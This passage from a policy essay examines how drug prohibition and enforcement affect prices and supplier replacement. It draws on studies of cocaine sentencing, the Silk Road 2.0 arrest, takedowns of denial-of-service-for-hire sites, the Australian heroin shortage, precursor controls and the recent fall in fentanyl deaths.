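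Caulkins and Reuter also cite David Boyum's argument that drug businesses almost never run out of cash, however badly they price their risks. A legal shop that charges too little goes bankrupt, but a dealer who charges too little for the risk of a ten-year sentence can keep paying his suppliers and staff until he is arrested. So when sentences get longer, it may take years for enough dealers to notice and either quit or raise their prices.

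Dealers may also misjudge the risk because it comes in small doses. Caulkins and MacCoun compare a year of selling with a single cycle, in which a dealer buys a batch of drugs, divides it up and sells it. They assume that a regular dealer completes 60 cycles a year:

| | One cycle | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no arrest or death | 99.3% | 64.2% |
| Profit if nothing goes wrong | $450 | $27,000 |

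Someone who would never accept the risks of a whole year might still try one cycle. About nine in ten regular dealers would get through their first three months without trouble, and many would conclude that the risk was low. Arrests also tend to cluster, because police use one dealer to catch others in his circle. Most dealers who are still free therefore know fewer arrested sellers than they would if arrests were spread evenly.

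The argument is plausible, but Caulkins and MacCoun acknowledge a weakness. In experiments, people often give too much weight to small chances of disaster. When the two researchers included this tendency in their calculations, nobody in any of their examples would choose to deal. Misjudgement could also explain why longer sentences failed to raise the price, but could not by itself make the price fall.

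The most convincing account combines these causes. Falling distribution costs and the end of early scarcity pushed the price down in the 1980s, and lower violence probably helped later. Dealers who underestimated the rising risk of prison, or were slow to notice it, did not demand full compensation for it. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

### What tougher punishment added

The price could have fallen for other reasons even if imprisonment kept it higher than it would have been. Kuziemko and Levitt tested this by comparing American states over time. They estimated cocaine prices from undercover federal agents' purchases and checked whether prices fell less in states where punishment increased more. Because they removed nationwide changes in price, a drop in smuggling costs across the country would not distort the result.

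The increase in punishment between 1985 and 1996 raised the price of cocaine by an estimated 5 to 15 percent. Most of the effect came from the number of drug arrests. An extra 280 arrests a year for every 100,000 residents was associated with a price 12 to 22 percent higher. The share of arrests that led to prison rose from 2.6 to 6.1 percent over the period but had no clear effect on the price.

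The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. Arrests per resident rose by about 30 percent in the data, and prison admissions per resident roughly tripled. If prison risk made up 24 percent of the price, tripling that risk should have raised the price by almost half.

The data are also poor. Undercover purchases are not a random sample of sales, and Kuziemko and Levitt had to discard the highest and lowest prices because the results made no sense with them included. The estimated effect of arrests on prices could also be biased in either direction. A surge in demand raises both the price and the number of dealers to arrest, which would make arrests look more effective than they are. If police make more arrests when drugs get cheaper, arrests would look less effective than they are.

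If demand for cocaine has a price elasticity of −1, a price rise of 5 to 15 percent would cut consumption by about the same percentage. Kuziemko and Levitt still thought that imprisonment on this scale had probably not been worth its cost.

### What the ban itself adds

Earlier researchers concluded from the huge gap between the prices of coca leaves and cocaine that the ban made cocaine 10 to 40 times as expensive as it would be if it were legal. Miron (2003) objected in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* that many legal goods have similar gaps. He found that cocaine sold for 262 times the price of its coca leaves and heroin for 844 times the price of its opium. But an espresso cost 126 to 148 times as much as its coffee beans, and beer in a bar cost 556 times as much as its barley.

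If legal drugs had the same mark-up as espresso, cocaine in the late 1990s cost about twice what it would have in a legal market, and heroin about six times. These estimates depend heavily on the choice of comparison. Ground coffee from a grocery sold for only about three times the price of its beans, and using that mark-up would make the ban's estimated effect far larger. Miron preferred espresso because dealers, like cafés, sell small amounts of a highly processed product.

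Miron also compared illegal cocaine with the legal cocaine that American doctors use as an anaesthetic, and found that the two cost about the same. But only one company made the legal drug in bulk in the United States, and European manufacturers charged just 13 to 22 percent of its price. After correcting for this monopoly mark-up, he estimated that illegal cocaine cost about four times as much as it would in a competitive legal market. A similar calculation for heroin gave a figure of 19 times, but it relied on more guesswork, including the assumption that legal heroin carried the same monopoly mark-up as legal cocaine.

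Miron combined the two methods and estimated that illegal cocaine cost 2 to 4 times its likely legal price, and heroin 6 to 19 times. His figures are lower than earlier ones partly because illegal sellers avoid taxes, safety rules and other regulations, which he estimated roughly double the price of legal goods.

Miron's estimate for cocaine and Caulkins and Reuter's cost breakdown conflict less than they first appear to. Subtracting the costs of importing, seizures, money laundering and compensation for danger leaves about 19 percent of the 1990 price. Doubling that to allow for taxes and regulation gives 38 percent, which would make the illegal price about 2.6 times the legal one. The true ratio could be higher, because legal firms would also package and sell the drug more efficiently.

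A ban can multiply the price of a drug even if harsher enforcement adds little. Miron stressed that his figures did not show whether more enforcement raises prices. He expected it to, but noted that the American record seemed to contradict this.

One reason for the difference is that many of the costs of illegality depend little on how severe the punishment is. A dealer cannot advertise, sue a supplier or invest in a factory, whether he faces two years in prison or ten. Punishment may also lose force as it becomes more common. Caulkins and MacCoun suggest that a second conviction harms a person's job prospects less than the first, and that prison carries less shame for someone with many friends who have been there.

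Comparisons between countries provide some evidence that tough enforcement still matters. Drugs cost more per gram in small amounts, and Caulkins and Reuter expected this mark-up to be steeper in the United States than in Britain because American enforcement is harsher. In one set of American data, the price per gram of cocaine roughly triples when the amount sold is a thousand times smaller. The British data imply an increase of about two and a half times. For heroin, the same American data show almost no difference from Britain, though newer data show a steeper American mark-up.

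Caulkins and Reuter conclude that a ban with modest enforcement, at about the American level of 1980, achieves most of the possible price increase in an established market. Aziani reports that a 2014 review by Pollack and Reuter likewise found only limited evidence that higher risks of seizure or arrest lead to lasting increases in retail prices. Caulkins and Reuter proposed halving the number of American drug prisoners, from about 500,000 to 250,000. They expected this to have only modest effects on prices and drug use, and pointed out that enforcement would still be much tougher than under President Reagan.

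## Predicting who takes a removed supplier's place

*Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001), a National Research Council assessment by a committee of American researchers, points out that sending an offender who commits 100 crimes a year to prison for two years prevents 200 crimes only if nobody else commits them instead. When the crimes are sales to willing buyers, another seller often steps in to make them.

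When a dealer is jailed, the number of sales the market loses depends on how long his place stays empty. Suppose he makes 100 sales a week and gets a two-year sentence. If nobody replaces him, the market loses 10,400 sales. If a colleague takes over after three days, it loses about 43, and doubling the sentence would not change that. This may partly explain why longer prison terms had so little effect on the price of cocaine, though a longer sentence can still frighten other dealers or delay the man's own return.

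Across a whole market, the average number of empty places is the number of sellers removed each month multiplied by the number of months it takes to fill a place. If police arrest five sellers a month, about one place is empty at any time when each takes a week to fill, and 30 are empty when each takes six months. The National Research Council said the key question was whether enforcement removes people faster than the market adapts, and concluded that nobody could answer it. There was not even a valid method for counting the dealers in a city.

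A gap in supply can close in four ways. The remaining sellers can sell more, newcomers can enter the trade, released sellers can return, and customers can buy from another place or website. These changes often happen together, but they differ in speed and leave different evidence.

### Colleagues, newcomers and returning sellers

The fastest replacement for a removed supplier is usually a colleague with time to spare. The researcher Richard Curtis described a crew of 12 sellers in New York who sold crack cocaine for two cousins. A seller typically received 120 vials, sold them for $5 each and kept 20 percent, so he earned $120 if he sold them all. When police arrested one seller, the others took over his hours. Many of them had only part-time lawful jobs and were already asking for more crack to sell.

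Arresting a boss did more damage than arresting a seller. The boss's sellers had to find another crew, and they looked only in the neighbourhood, where they knew the bosses and the customers. Among strangers they ran a higher risk of arrest and might have had to accept a smaller cut. Starting a new crew took about $20,000 for a kilogram of cocaine. The National Research Council expected arrested sellers to be completely replaced, but arrested bosses perhaps only partially.

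Spare capacity therefore speeds up this route, and a shortage of stock, money or trusted customers slows it down. To detect this route, researchers would need each seller's sales before and after the arrest. Buyers' reviews on online drug markets roughly indicate those sales.

Newcomers take longer, since they have to find both a supplier and customers. The criminologist Alfred Blumstein saw signs of newcomers in American arrest records. The drug arrest rate of non-white juveniles almost tripled between 1985 and 1989, and so did the national rate of imprisonment for drug offences. Blumstein concluded that dealers were recruiting teenagers both to replace imprisoned adults and to meet growing demand. The arrest figures don't show how much each reason contributed.

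Torres, D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2021), in *The Replacements*, tested the idea more directly. They reasoned that imprisoning established dealers reduces competition and makes room for beginners. They used a multilevel model, which can combine data on individuals with data on the population around them. They found that a one-unit rise in the drug incarceration rate increased the odds that a first-time offender was prosecuted for selling drugs by 15 percent. Because odds differ from probability, if 20 in every 100 first-time offenders faced such a charge, this increase would raise the number to about 22.

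The result is consistent with new dealers replacing imprisoned ones, but it could have other causes. Where police and prosecutors take a harder line on drugs, they imprison more established dealers and also charge more beginners, even if no more people start dealing. A rise in demand could also increase both numbers. The dates when people began selling would be better evidence than the dates of their first arrests, which depend on when police caught them. Researchers could get those starting dates from interviews with dealers or from the opening dates of sellers' online accounts.

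Sellers who come back already have the contacts and skills that newcomers lack. How soon a jailed street dealer can return depends on his sentence, and poor job prospects after prison push him back towards dealing. The National Research Council could not say whether prison makes people more or less likely to deal again. If a released dealer returns while his replacement is still working, the trade may have more sellers than before the arrest. Linking records of prison releases to later arrests would reveal some of these returns. Online, a seller who stays out of prison can be back within hours under a new address, much as a reseller of AI access may open new accounts after a company bans the old ones.

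### Customers who find another source

Customers can also switch to existing suppliers without anyone new joining the trade. An arrest may barely affect customers who already buy from several crews, but someone who knows only one dealer and distrusts strangers will take longer to switch.

Researchers who look for such movement often look too close to the original spot. In Oakland, California, the SMART programme combined arrests and street stops with stricter enforcement of housing and fire codes at places where people sold drugs. Afterwards, police contacts with dealers in the surrounding two blocks fell at 40 percent of the sites and rose at only 6 percent. Dealing had apparently not just moved nearby, but the National Research Council notes that it could have moved further than two blocks, or indoors, where police would have had fewer contacts with dealers.

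Overdoses are indirect evidence of what buyers do after losing a supplier. People who lose their usual supply of opioids, such as heroin or fentanyl, quickly lose some of their tolerance. Brown University's *Fatal overdoses increase after police seize drugs, study finds* (2023) reports that researchers who studied Indianapolis thought these people generally look for a new supply, whose strength they do not know. A rise in overdoses soon after a drug seizure would then suggest that buyers had found another source.

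Ray, Korzeniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis Exploring the Effect of Law Enforcement Drug Market Disruptions*, looked for such a rise in the county that contains Indianapolis. In 2020 and 2021, police there recorded 2,110 opioid seizures and 3,039 stimulant seizures, and 1,171 people died of overdoses. The researchers counted the overdoses near each seizure, then shuffled the seizure dates 200 times to estimate how many would have occurred nearby by chance.

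Within 500 metres and seven days of an opioid seizure, there were twice as many fatal overdoses as expected. The excess was much smaller over 21 days, with 23.6 deaths for every 100 seizures. Chance would have produced between 18.0 and 22.7, so the actual figure was about 16 percent above the middle of that range. Stimulant seizures had a weaker association with overdoses, significant only within 100 metres and seven days.

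Shuffling changes the dates but not the places, so a neighbourhood that always has many overdoses could not produce this result. A temporary surge could, because an unusually strong batch of fentanyl might kill several people in a street and also bring the police there. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the periods before and after each seizure, and found that deaths after opioid seizures exceeded deaths before them by more than chance would explain. They did not claim to have shown cause and effect. They did not know whether the people caught with the drugs were dealers or customers, and they counted each confiscated item separately, so one raid could count several times.

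Kral, Humphrey and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement Drug Seizures and Opioid-Involved Overdose Mortality*, found a similar pattern in San Francisco. They examined about 2,650 seizures that involved a charge of distributing drugs and 1,833 deaths involving opioids, from January 2020 to August 2023. The table gives the estimated increase in the risk of a fatal overdose after a seizure:

| Distance from the seizure | Within one day | Within seven days |
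|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 74% | 27% |
| 250 metres | 39% | 18% |
| 500 metres | 29% | 12% |

The effect fades with time and distance, as it should if the seizures cause it. The 74 percent estimate is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 6 to 183 percent. People may also buy drugs in one place and overdose in another.

The researchers in both cities took their results as a warning that seizures may lead to more deaths. Michigan Public (2023) reported the Indianapolis findings alongside a proposal in the US Congress to toughen penalties for dealing xylazine, another synthetic drug. The studies cannot show whether tougher enforcement would help overall, because they follow overdoses for only one to three weeks. If it discouraged some people from ever starting, the benefit would take years to appear. The studies do suggest that suppliers are replaced, since the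 results fit the idea that many buyers find a new source within days, but neither team observed anyone buying drugs.

### The arrest of an online pill seller

In May 2014 American police arrested the leader of a group that made and sold illegal tranquillisers and other drugs online. They then used his account on Silk Road 2.0, a large online drug market, to send deliveries to his customers, and arrested close to 60 of them. The news came out in early June. Chan, He and colleagues (2020) used this case in *Shedding Light on the Dark* to test how an arrest affects the sellers who remain.

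The researchers used buyers' reviews as a measure of sales, and compared American sellers on Silk Road 2.0 with sellers outside the United States on two rival sites where no arrests had occurred. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change on the rival sites to estimate what would have happened on Silk Road 2.0 without the arrests. Sales by American sellers fell by 77 percent relative to the rival sites. The number of remaining sellers fell by 59 percent, and average sales per seller fell by 36 percent. In the published version, these last two falls were 56 and 39 percent, according to INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web* (2023), a press release from the association behind the journal.

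The arrested group had accounted for only 0.3 percent of the site's weekly transactions, so its removal cannot explain these losses. Chan and colleagues attribute them to fear. Sellers in other countries also cut back, although American police were much less likely to reach them. The effect was at least four times as large on small sellers as on large ones, and it was stronger on recent arrivals than on established sellers. The researchers recommend arresting selected large sellers as a cheaper alternative to shutting down whole sites.

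The libertarian magazine Reason drew the opposite conclusion from the published paper. Its article *The Economics of Prohibition Doom Plans To Reduce Drug Use* stresses that the larger sellers' sales rose after the arrest and that average drug prices on the site did not change. Small sellers had cut their prices to clear their stock before leaving. On this reading, the larger sellers took over the business that frightened small sellers gave up.

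The dispute is over where the lost sales went, and comparing a policed site with its rivals can mislead if buyers move between them. Suppose Silk Road 2.0 and a rival each handled 100 sales a week, and 20 of those weekly sales then moved from Silk Road 2.0, which was policed, to the rival. Silk Road 2.0 would have 80 sales and the rival 120, so Silk Road 2.0 would appear to have lost a third of its sales relative to the rival, although total sales had not changed.

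Chan and colleagues looked for such movement and found no significant rise in transactions on the two rival sites and no surge of new sellers there. Few of the new sellers used a name known from Silk Road 2.0. But sellers who fear the police have good reason to change their names, and nobody recorded sales on smaller sites or on the street. In the published version, as Reason points out, the researchers concede they cannot make claims about sellers' migration.

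They make a good case that a single arrest scared many sellers away from one site for several months, but they have not shown that people bought fewer drugs. In September 2014, three months after news of the arrest, the site still had about 150,000 active users and monthly sales of at least $8 million. Police shut it down in November, so the longer-term effect of the arrest is unknown.

### Takedowns of attack-for-hire services

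The market for denial-of-service attacks is easier to measure because each attack leaves traces that researchers can count, whoever sold it. Such an attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Some websites sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, through subscriptions that start at a few dollars a month. Teenagers have used them to disrupt online school exams or knock opponents out of games.

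Police have seized such services repeatedly. In December 2018 they seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests. Attacks fell for a few weeks, and the largest surviving services gained business from those that had closed. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger campaign that began four years later. On 14 December 2022 police seized 49 addresses belonging to 48 services, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 they seized another 13 addresses belonging to 11 services, nine of which they had already hit in December.

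Of the 48 services in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most of those that returned used an address almost identical to the old one, and some gave customers extra subscription days to make up for the interruption. All 11 services in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. The median time between registering a new address and having a working site fell from eight hours to two.

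Few customers moved to the replacement sites. Before the first wave of seizures, the seized sites received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks afterwards, the replacements together received about 5,000 a day, and Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90 percent. The second wave cut visits to the replacement sites by a further 70 percent, but that traffic recovered within two weeks.

Several obstacles kept customers away. They had to open new accounts, and many may not have known the new web addresses. A major directory of attack services shut down after the first wave, and search engines removed most of the services from their results. Customers who tried to visit the seized sites got a police notice instead, which let the researchers see who came. Of about 653,000 internet addresses, 75 percent connected to only one seized site, but the rest connected to at least two, so at least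 some customers already knew of an alternative.

The number of attacks fell too. The researchers had four sources for this: two networks of decoy computers that record attacks, alerts from customers of the network company NETSCOUT, and totals that the services publish about themselves. These were the approximate weekly figures before and after the first wave:

| Source | Before | After | Change |
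|---|---|---|---|
| First decoy network | 45,000 | 25,000 | −44% |
| Second decoy network | 80,000 | 40,000 | −50% |
| NETSCOUT, attack types most linked to hired services | 100,000 | 70,000 | −30% |
| NETSCOUT, other attack types | 300,000 | 240,000 | −20% |
| Services' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −18% |

The fall in the other attack types was not statistically significant. Vu and colleagues put the overall reduction at 20 to 40 percent. Using statistical models that allow for trends and the time of year, they estimate significant falls of 13 to 43 percent, depending on the source.

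Even these estimates may be too high. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources also recorded a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Besides the takedown, the campaign included arrests, police advertisements aimed at would-be buyers, and fake attack services that the UK's National Crime Agency set up to warn customers. It is therefore uncertain how much of the reduction the takedown itself caused.

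Within about six weeks of the first wave, attacks had returned to their previous level, and on one decoy network they rose above it. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the sources. If attacks had stayed 40 percent below normal for the full six weeks, the total reduction would have equalled 2.4 weeks of normal activity, or less than 5 percent of a year's attacks.

Small new services seem to have closed much of the gap, though none won a large share of the market. Two major services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that services reported, survived both waves. They kept growing at about their earlier pace but, unlike the large services of 2018, did not absorb the closed services' business. After the second wave, however, one major service took over part of the seized services' business, though it grew much less than the leading service had in 2018. Some customers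 may also have turned to other kinds of attack.

### Measuring recovery after a takedown

Of the sites seized in the first wave that would ever return, more than half were back online by the next evening. But the returning sites had lost most of their visitors, and nearly half of the services never reopened. Judging the wave only by whether sites were back online would therefore have understated its effect. The speed of a return shows how easily an operator can buy a new web address, but little about whether he still has customers.

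The count of visitors would have misled in the other direction, by making it look as if the market had collapsed. The loss of 80 to 90 percent covers only the services that police had seized, so it doesn't distinguish customers who gave up from those who moved to a competitor. Visits are also an imperfect measure of business. One customer's software kept sending attack requests to a seized service for months, apparently without anyone noticing that it no longer worked.

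The number of attacks is the closest measure of what the police wanted to reduce, but it doesn't show who carried them out. By that measure, the first wave had achieved nothing by February 2023, even though it had put 23 services out of business and left different people running the trade. The result also depends on when attacks are counted. Police would have found a large drop after two weeks but no change after two months.

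Arrests and seizures are worse guides than any of these because they measure what police did. The National Research Council explains that smugglers may send extra shipments to replace seized drugs, in which case supply falls by less than the amount seized, or perhaps not at all. Seizures may also scare smugglers off, which reduces supply by more than the amount seized. Arrests can rise because there are more dealers, because dealers have become careless, or because police are trying harder.

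A useful assessment therefore needs at least two measurements over several months. One should follow the suppliers that police removed and record how many return and how much business they regain. The other should cover the whole market, including suppliers that police left alone, and compare sales with the level expected from past trends and seasonal patterns. If the removed suppliers stay small while the market recovers, others have replaced them. If the market stays down too, buyers may have stopped or moved somewhere the data don't cover. Prices elsewhere help to distinguish these possibilities, because a real shortage should raise them.

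### Reasons to expect incomplete replacement

The strongest evidence that removed suppliers are not automatically replaced is that many operators quit. The operators of two of the 23 services that stayed closed said openly that they were giving up, and offered their web addresses and software for sale or looked for freelance programming work. One operator wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable. On Silk Road 2.0, more than half of the sellers left after an arrest that removed only one competitor.

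But those who quit may have been the easiest to replace. The small and recent sellers on Silk Road 2.0 had little invested in the site, while the large ones stayed and sold more. Among the attack services, about half gave up after the first seizure, but all of those police seized in the second wave came back. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the weakly committed, or that dispersing the rest takes more waves. If the first explanation is right, each further takedown achieves less, because it hits people who have already shown they will return.

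A seller who is shut down can replace a web address more easily than a reputation. Buyers in an illegal market rely on experience or reviews, and a new site under a similar name could be a fraud or a police trap. This hurts the returning seller, but it keeps the market from recovering only if his customers distrust every alternative. The attack services' customers evidently found other sellers they were willing to use. An established reputation can also make a seller more persistent, because he would lose it by leaving.

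Skills and contacts matter most where they are scarce, which they don't seem to be among attack services. Many operators of these services started out as customers. Some services also resell attacks that larger ones carry out, so a newcomer doesn't need to build everything himself. But this dependence can be a weakness. Ten suppliers handled 97 percent of the automated requests that reached the seized sites, and those requests fell by about 80 percent within a week of the first wave.

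International drug smugglers need much more, including contacts in the countries where the drug is made and through which it passes, and money for bribes, boats or planes. The National Research Council therefore expected high-level traffickers to be the hardest to replace, though it had no data to test this. But under American law at the time, selling five grams of crack brought the same five-year minimum sentence as selling 500 grams of powder cocaine, so street sellers whom a colleague could replace within days received the penalties of wholesalers.

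These findings support different predictions for different suppliers. Removing a street seller will barely interrupt supply if his crew has others who can take over. Removing his boss will interrupt it more, and losing a smuggler with rare contacts, or a chemical that few companies make, might reduce it for a long time. A website that sells a simple service will probably lose most of its customers for good if it is taken down, but other sites will serve them within weeks. If each takedown of attack services suppressed attacks for six weeks, police would need about nine a year to keep attacks down, and the failure of the second wave suggests that even this might not work. A more modest aim is to time takedowns for the weeks that matter most. Police usually act shortly before Christmas, when more people are playing online games and demand for attacks is high.

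## Finding the points where a supply cut can last

If smugglers with rare contacts and makers of special chemicals are the hardest suppliers to replace, enforcement should work best where a trade depends on them. A bottleneck of this kind is an input or stage of supply that few can provide and that is slow to replace.

Street dealing involves too many people to be a bottleneck. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that about a million Americans sell cocaine at retail each year, or about 3,300 in a metropolitan area of a million people. A few hundred simultaneous arrests, which police regard as a large crackdown, would remove only about a tenth of those sellers. At the other end of the chain, more than two million people grew poppies or harvested opium in Afghanistan in the mid-2000s. The fewest people work in between, as exporters and smugglers, but many others could take over even their work.

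Caulkins and Reuter found no clear case in which arresting many dealers at once disrupted a market. Another approach is to take away something that every supplier relies on, such as a smuggling route or an ingredient, so that all of them have to adapt together. These are some of the best-measured shortages, whatever their cause, with the price of a pure gram before and during each:

| Market | Before | During | Change |
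|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, United States | $190 (1989) | $235 (1990) | +24% |
| Methamphetamine, United States | $160 (1994) | $254 (1995) | +59% |
| Methamphetamine, United States | $178 (1997) | $256 (1998) | +44% |
| Heroin, Australia | $750 (2000) | $2,250 (2001) | +200% |

Yearly prices don't show short peaks. The cocaine shortage lasted about 18 months, and at its worst point the price was 50 to 100 percent above normal. It was apparently caused by both American enforcement and the Colombian government's war with traffickers based in Medellín.

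### Heroin in Australia

In 1999, 1,116 Australians aged 15 to 54 died of opioid overdoses, according to *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"*. In January 2001 heroin suddenly became scarce throughout the country, and its price tripled. Caulkins and Reuter report that overdoses fell by as much as 80 percent within three months. Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, reports that opioid overdose deaths fell by 60 percent.

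Those effects are large even for a tripled price. With an elasticity of −0.5, that increase would have cut consumption by only 42 percent and raised spending on heroin by 73 percent. But weaker heroin is also less likely to kill, and some users had trouble finding any.

The shortage was worst from January to April 2001. *Using intervention time series analyses* reports that regular users could later find heroin again, but it was more expensive and less pure than in the 1990s. In 2003 a gram of pure heroin still cost $1,500, twice the price in 2000.

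One explanation for the shortage involves three large seizures in 2000 from a smuggling organisation that supplied Australia and Canada. In January police seized 126 kilograms at Bangkok airport, but the organisation kept operating. In September they seized about 100 kilograms in Vancouver, where the heroin market did not detectably change over the next 30 days. The Canadian investigation then led to a front company in Fiji, which police dismantled in October, seizing another 357 kilograms. Australian police said the operation exposed a sophisticated method of concealment and removed some very important smugglers.

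Some analysts believe this persuaded Asian trafficking groups to look for easier markets. If they are right, losing the route and the people mattered more than losing the heroin, which traffickers can usually replace at wholesale cost. Others doubt that enforcement caused the shortage.

Researchers also disagree about whether "shortage" is the right word. *Identification and quantification of change in Australian illicit drug markets* describes Dietze and Fitzgerald's argument that heroin had been unusually plentiful in the late 1990s and that supply then returned to its earlier level. The high price in 2003 doesn't settle this, because the price in 2000 may have been abnormally low.

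Many users initially took more cocaine and amphetamines instead. In *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, Reuter told the magazine Filter that a fair reading would still show substantial benefits, despite the immediate rise in methamphetamine use. Some of those benefits may outlast a shortage. Most people who ever try a drug first do so within a narrow range of ages, so a teenager who can't find heroin for two or three years may never start.

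### Ingredients for methamphetamine

Methamphetamine producers need particular chemicals, called precursors, some of which also have lawful uses. Governments can therefore regulate the companies that make and sell these chemicals without having to find secret laboratories.

American controls on these chemicals caused several shortages. The price of methamphetamine rose by 59 percent in 1995, and hospital data suggest that overdoses fell for a time. But by 1997 the price had dropped most of the way back, to $178 a gram. Prices generally return to normal within a year or two because suppliers change their methods or find new materials, according to Caulkins and Reuter, who cite a 2009 study by Dobkin and Nicosia. Filter reports that tighter American rules in the 2000s reduced availability for some months, after which methamphetamine became more plentiful, potent and harmful.

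Ingredient controls can also change who runs the trade without shrinking it. Small producers made most of the methamphetamine in the Czech Republic. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that regulation there did not clearly reduce arrests or poisonings, and that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved. If small producers cannot get around a control, larger organisations that can may take over their customers.

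Well-known shortages are a biased sample, because controls that changed nothing attract little attention. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* describes past reductions in supply as isolated and temporary, and states that it is unclear why these efforts worked when others did not.

### LSD and Chinese opium

LSD became scarce in the United States around 2001. Grimm (2009) attributes the shortage to the imprisonment of a few key producers, including the largest one in 2001, and Caulkins and Reuter find this account credible. Distribution had already suffered by then, because sellers had relied on concerts by the Grateful Dead, whose singer Jerry Garcia died in 1995, and by Phish, which stopped touring in 2000. The arrests hit a small trade that was also losing places to sell, so it is hard to say what they would have achieved alone. In 2010 Caulkins and Reuter still counted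 LSD among the drugs with small markets.

China's suppression of opium in the 1950s was a far larger reversal. Caulkins and Reuter call it perhaps the last time an entire country turned a mass drug market back into a small one. They also mention a movement in Myanmar that drastically reduced opium production in the area it controlled between 1998 and 2007. Both campaigns used coercion incompatible with even modest civil rights, and Caulkins and Reuter know of no democratic government that has had similar success.

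American markets for cocaine and heroin also shrank between 1900 and 1930, but this case may be different because the drugs had only just become illegal. The decline may have come from customers unwilling to buy on a black market.

### The case for a fentanyl supply shock

American deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) argues that a major disruption in supply was partly responsible for the fall, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

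Their first evidence is a drop in purity. Petrova reports that fentanyl powder seized by American authorities averaged about 25 percent purity at its peak in 2023 and about 11 percent by the end of 2024. Filter objects that weaker powder does not mean fewer bags for sale. But if the price of a bag hasn't changed, each pure gram costs about 2.3 times as much.

The number of fentanyl seizures also fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. The fall could mean that police were looking less hard, though Vangelov and colleagues think this unlikely for such a politically important drug. On the discussion site Reddit, complaints of a fentanyl "drought" increased sharply from July 2023. They became so common that moderators banned them for a while, and they surged again when the ban ended in mid-2024. People who post on Reddit are not typical fentanyl users, but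 they had no stake in the government's account of events.

The comparison with Canada is meant to identify the cause. Mexican groups make most of the fentanyl sold in the United States, while Canadian traffickers largely make their own, so a disruption in Mexico or at its border should not have affected Canada. Yet opioid deaths in Canada began falling in the third quarter of 2023, and laboratories there found that dealers were replacing fentanyl with related drugs. Producers in both Mexico and Canada depended on Chinese chemicals.

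According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026), China acted against that trade after an agreement with the United States in November 2023, arresting about 300 people and restricting roughly 55 more substances. The Chinese embassy said the government had closed 286 companies by August 2025. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of foreign customers, and the Columbia Gorge News quotes the agency's assessment that many producers in Mexico were "having difficulty obtaining some key precursor chemicals".

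Deaths started falling months before the agreement, which makes it harder to credit the agreement with the decline. Humphreys suggests that China may have begun its crackdown earlier without announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, finds that implausible because the Chinese government would have wanted to publicise its efforts.

### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

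Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested the purity argument region by region. If stronger fentanyl kills more people, deaths should have risen while purity was rising. The table shows how the monthly rate of fentanyl deaths changed:

| Region | July 2022 to September 2023, purity up from 12.8% to 25.8% | October 2023 to September 2024, purity down from 24.7% to 11.2% |
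|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths rose along with purity only in the West. Deaths fell everywhere in the second period, but two things can decline together without being connected. To show this, Dasgupta and colleagues compared overdose deaths with inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which affects how a drug acts on the body. The correlations were +0.63 and −0.73, both stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. Both correlations changed sign once the researchers removed the shared trends, as one might expect if they were coincidental.

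They then used the same method on purity, checking whether unexpected changes in purity came with unexpected changes in deaths in the same month. They estimated that in the second period each percentage point of purity accounted for 0.010 to 0.027 monthly deaths per 100,000 people, depending on the region. Taken at face value, the 13.5-point fall in purity would account for about a fifth of the fall in deaths in the South and 35 to 40 percent elsewhere. But only the estimates for the Northeast and Midwest were statistically significant, and the method misses any effects in later months.

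The purity figures may be misleading. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA focused on testing seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy. That would exaggerate the peak and so the later fall. Only 14 percent of the powder samples in 2023 came from the West, the one region where purity and deaths had risen together.

This criticism also weakens the rebuttal. A poor measure of purity could fail to track deaths even if a real shortage was saving lives. Dasgupta and colleagues also had only 15 months of data for one period and 12 for the other. In British Columbia, where public services test drugs that users bring in, a rise of one percentage point in fentanyl concentration was associated with 0.072 more deaths per 100,000 people. The relationship varied greatly between districts and was absent in some.

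Urine tests offer a check on the DEA's finding that fentanyl purity fell, and they do not depend on police seizures. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) reports results from patients in addiction treatment. Their fentanyl concentrations fell by 38 percent in the Northeast, 34 percent in the Midwest and 65 percent in the South between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. Patients could have been taking smaller amounts of equally strong fentanyl, but the results make it hard to dismiss the fall in purity as a product of DEA sampling.

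Overdose deaths began falling in many places before the supply shock, which is a bigger problem for the view that a single shock explains the decline. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, reports that death rates peaked in eight states in 2020, 17 more in 2021 and another 20 before mid-2023. In Toronto, deaths peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, but fentanyl stayed potent until early 2024.

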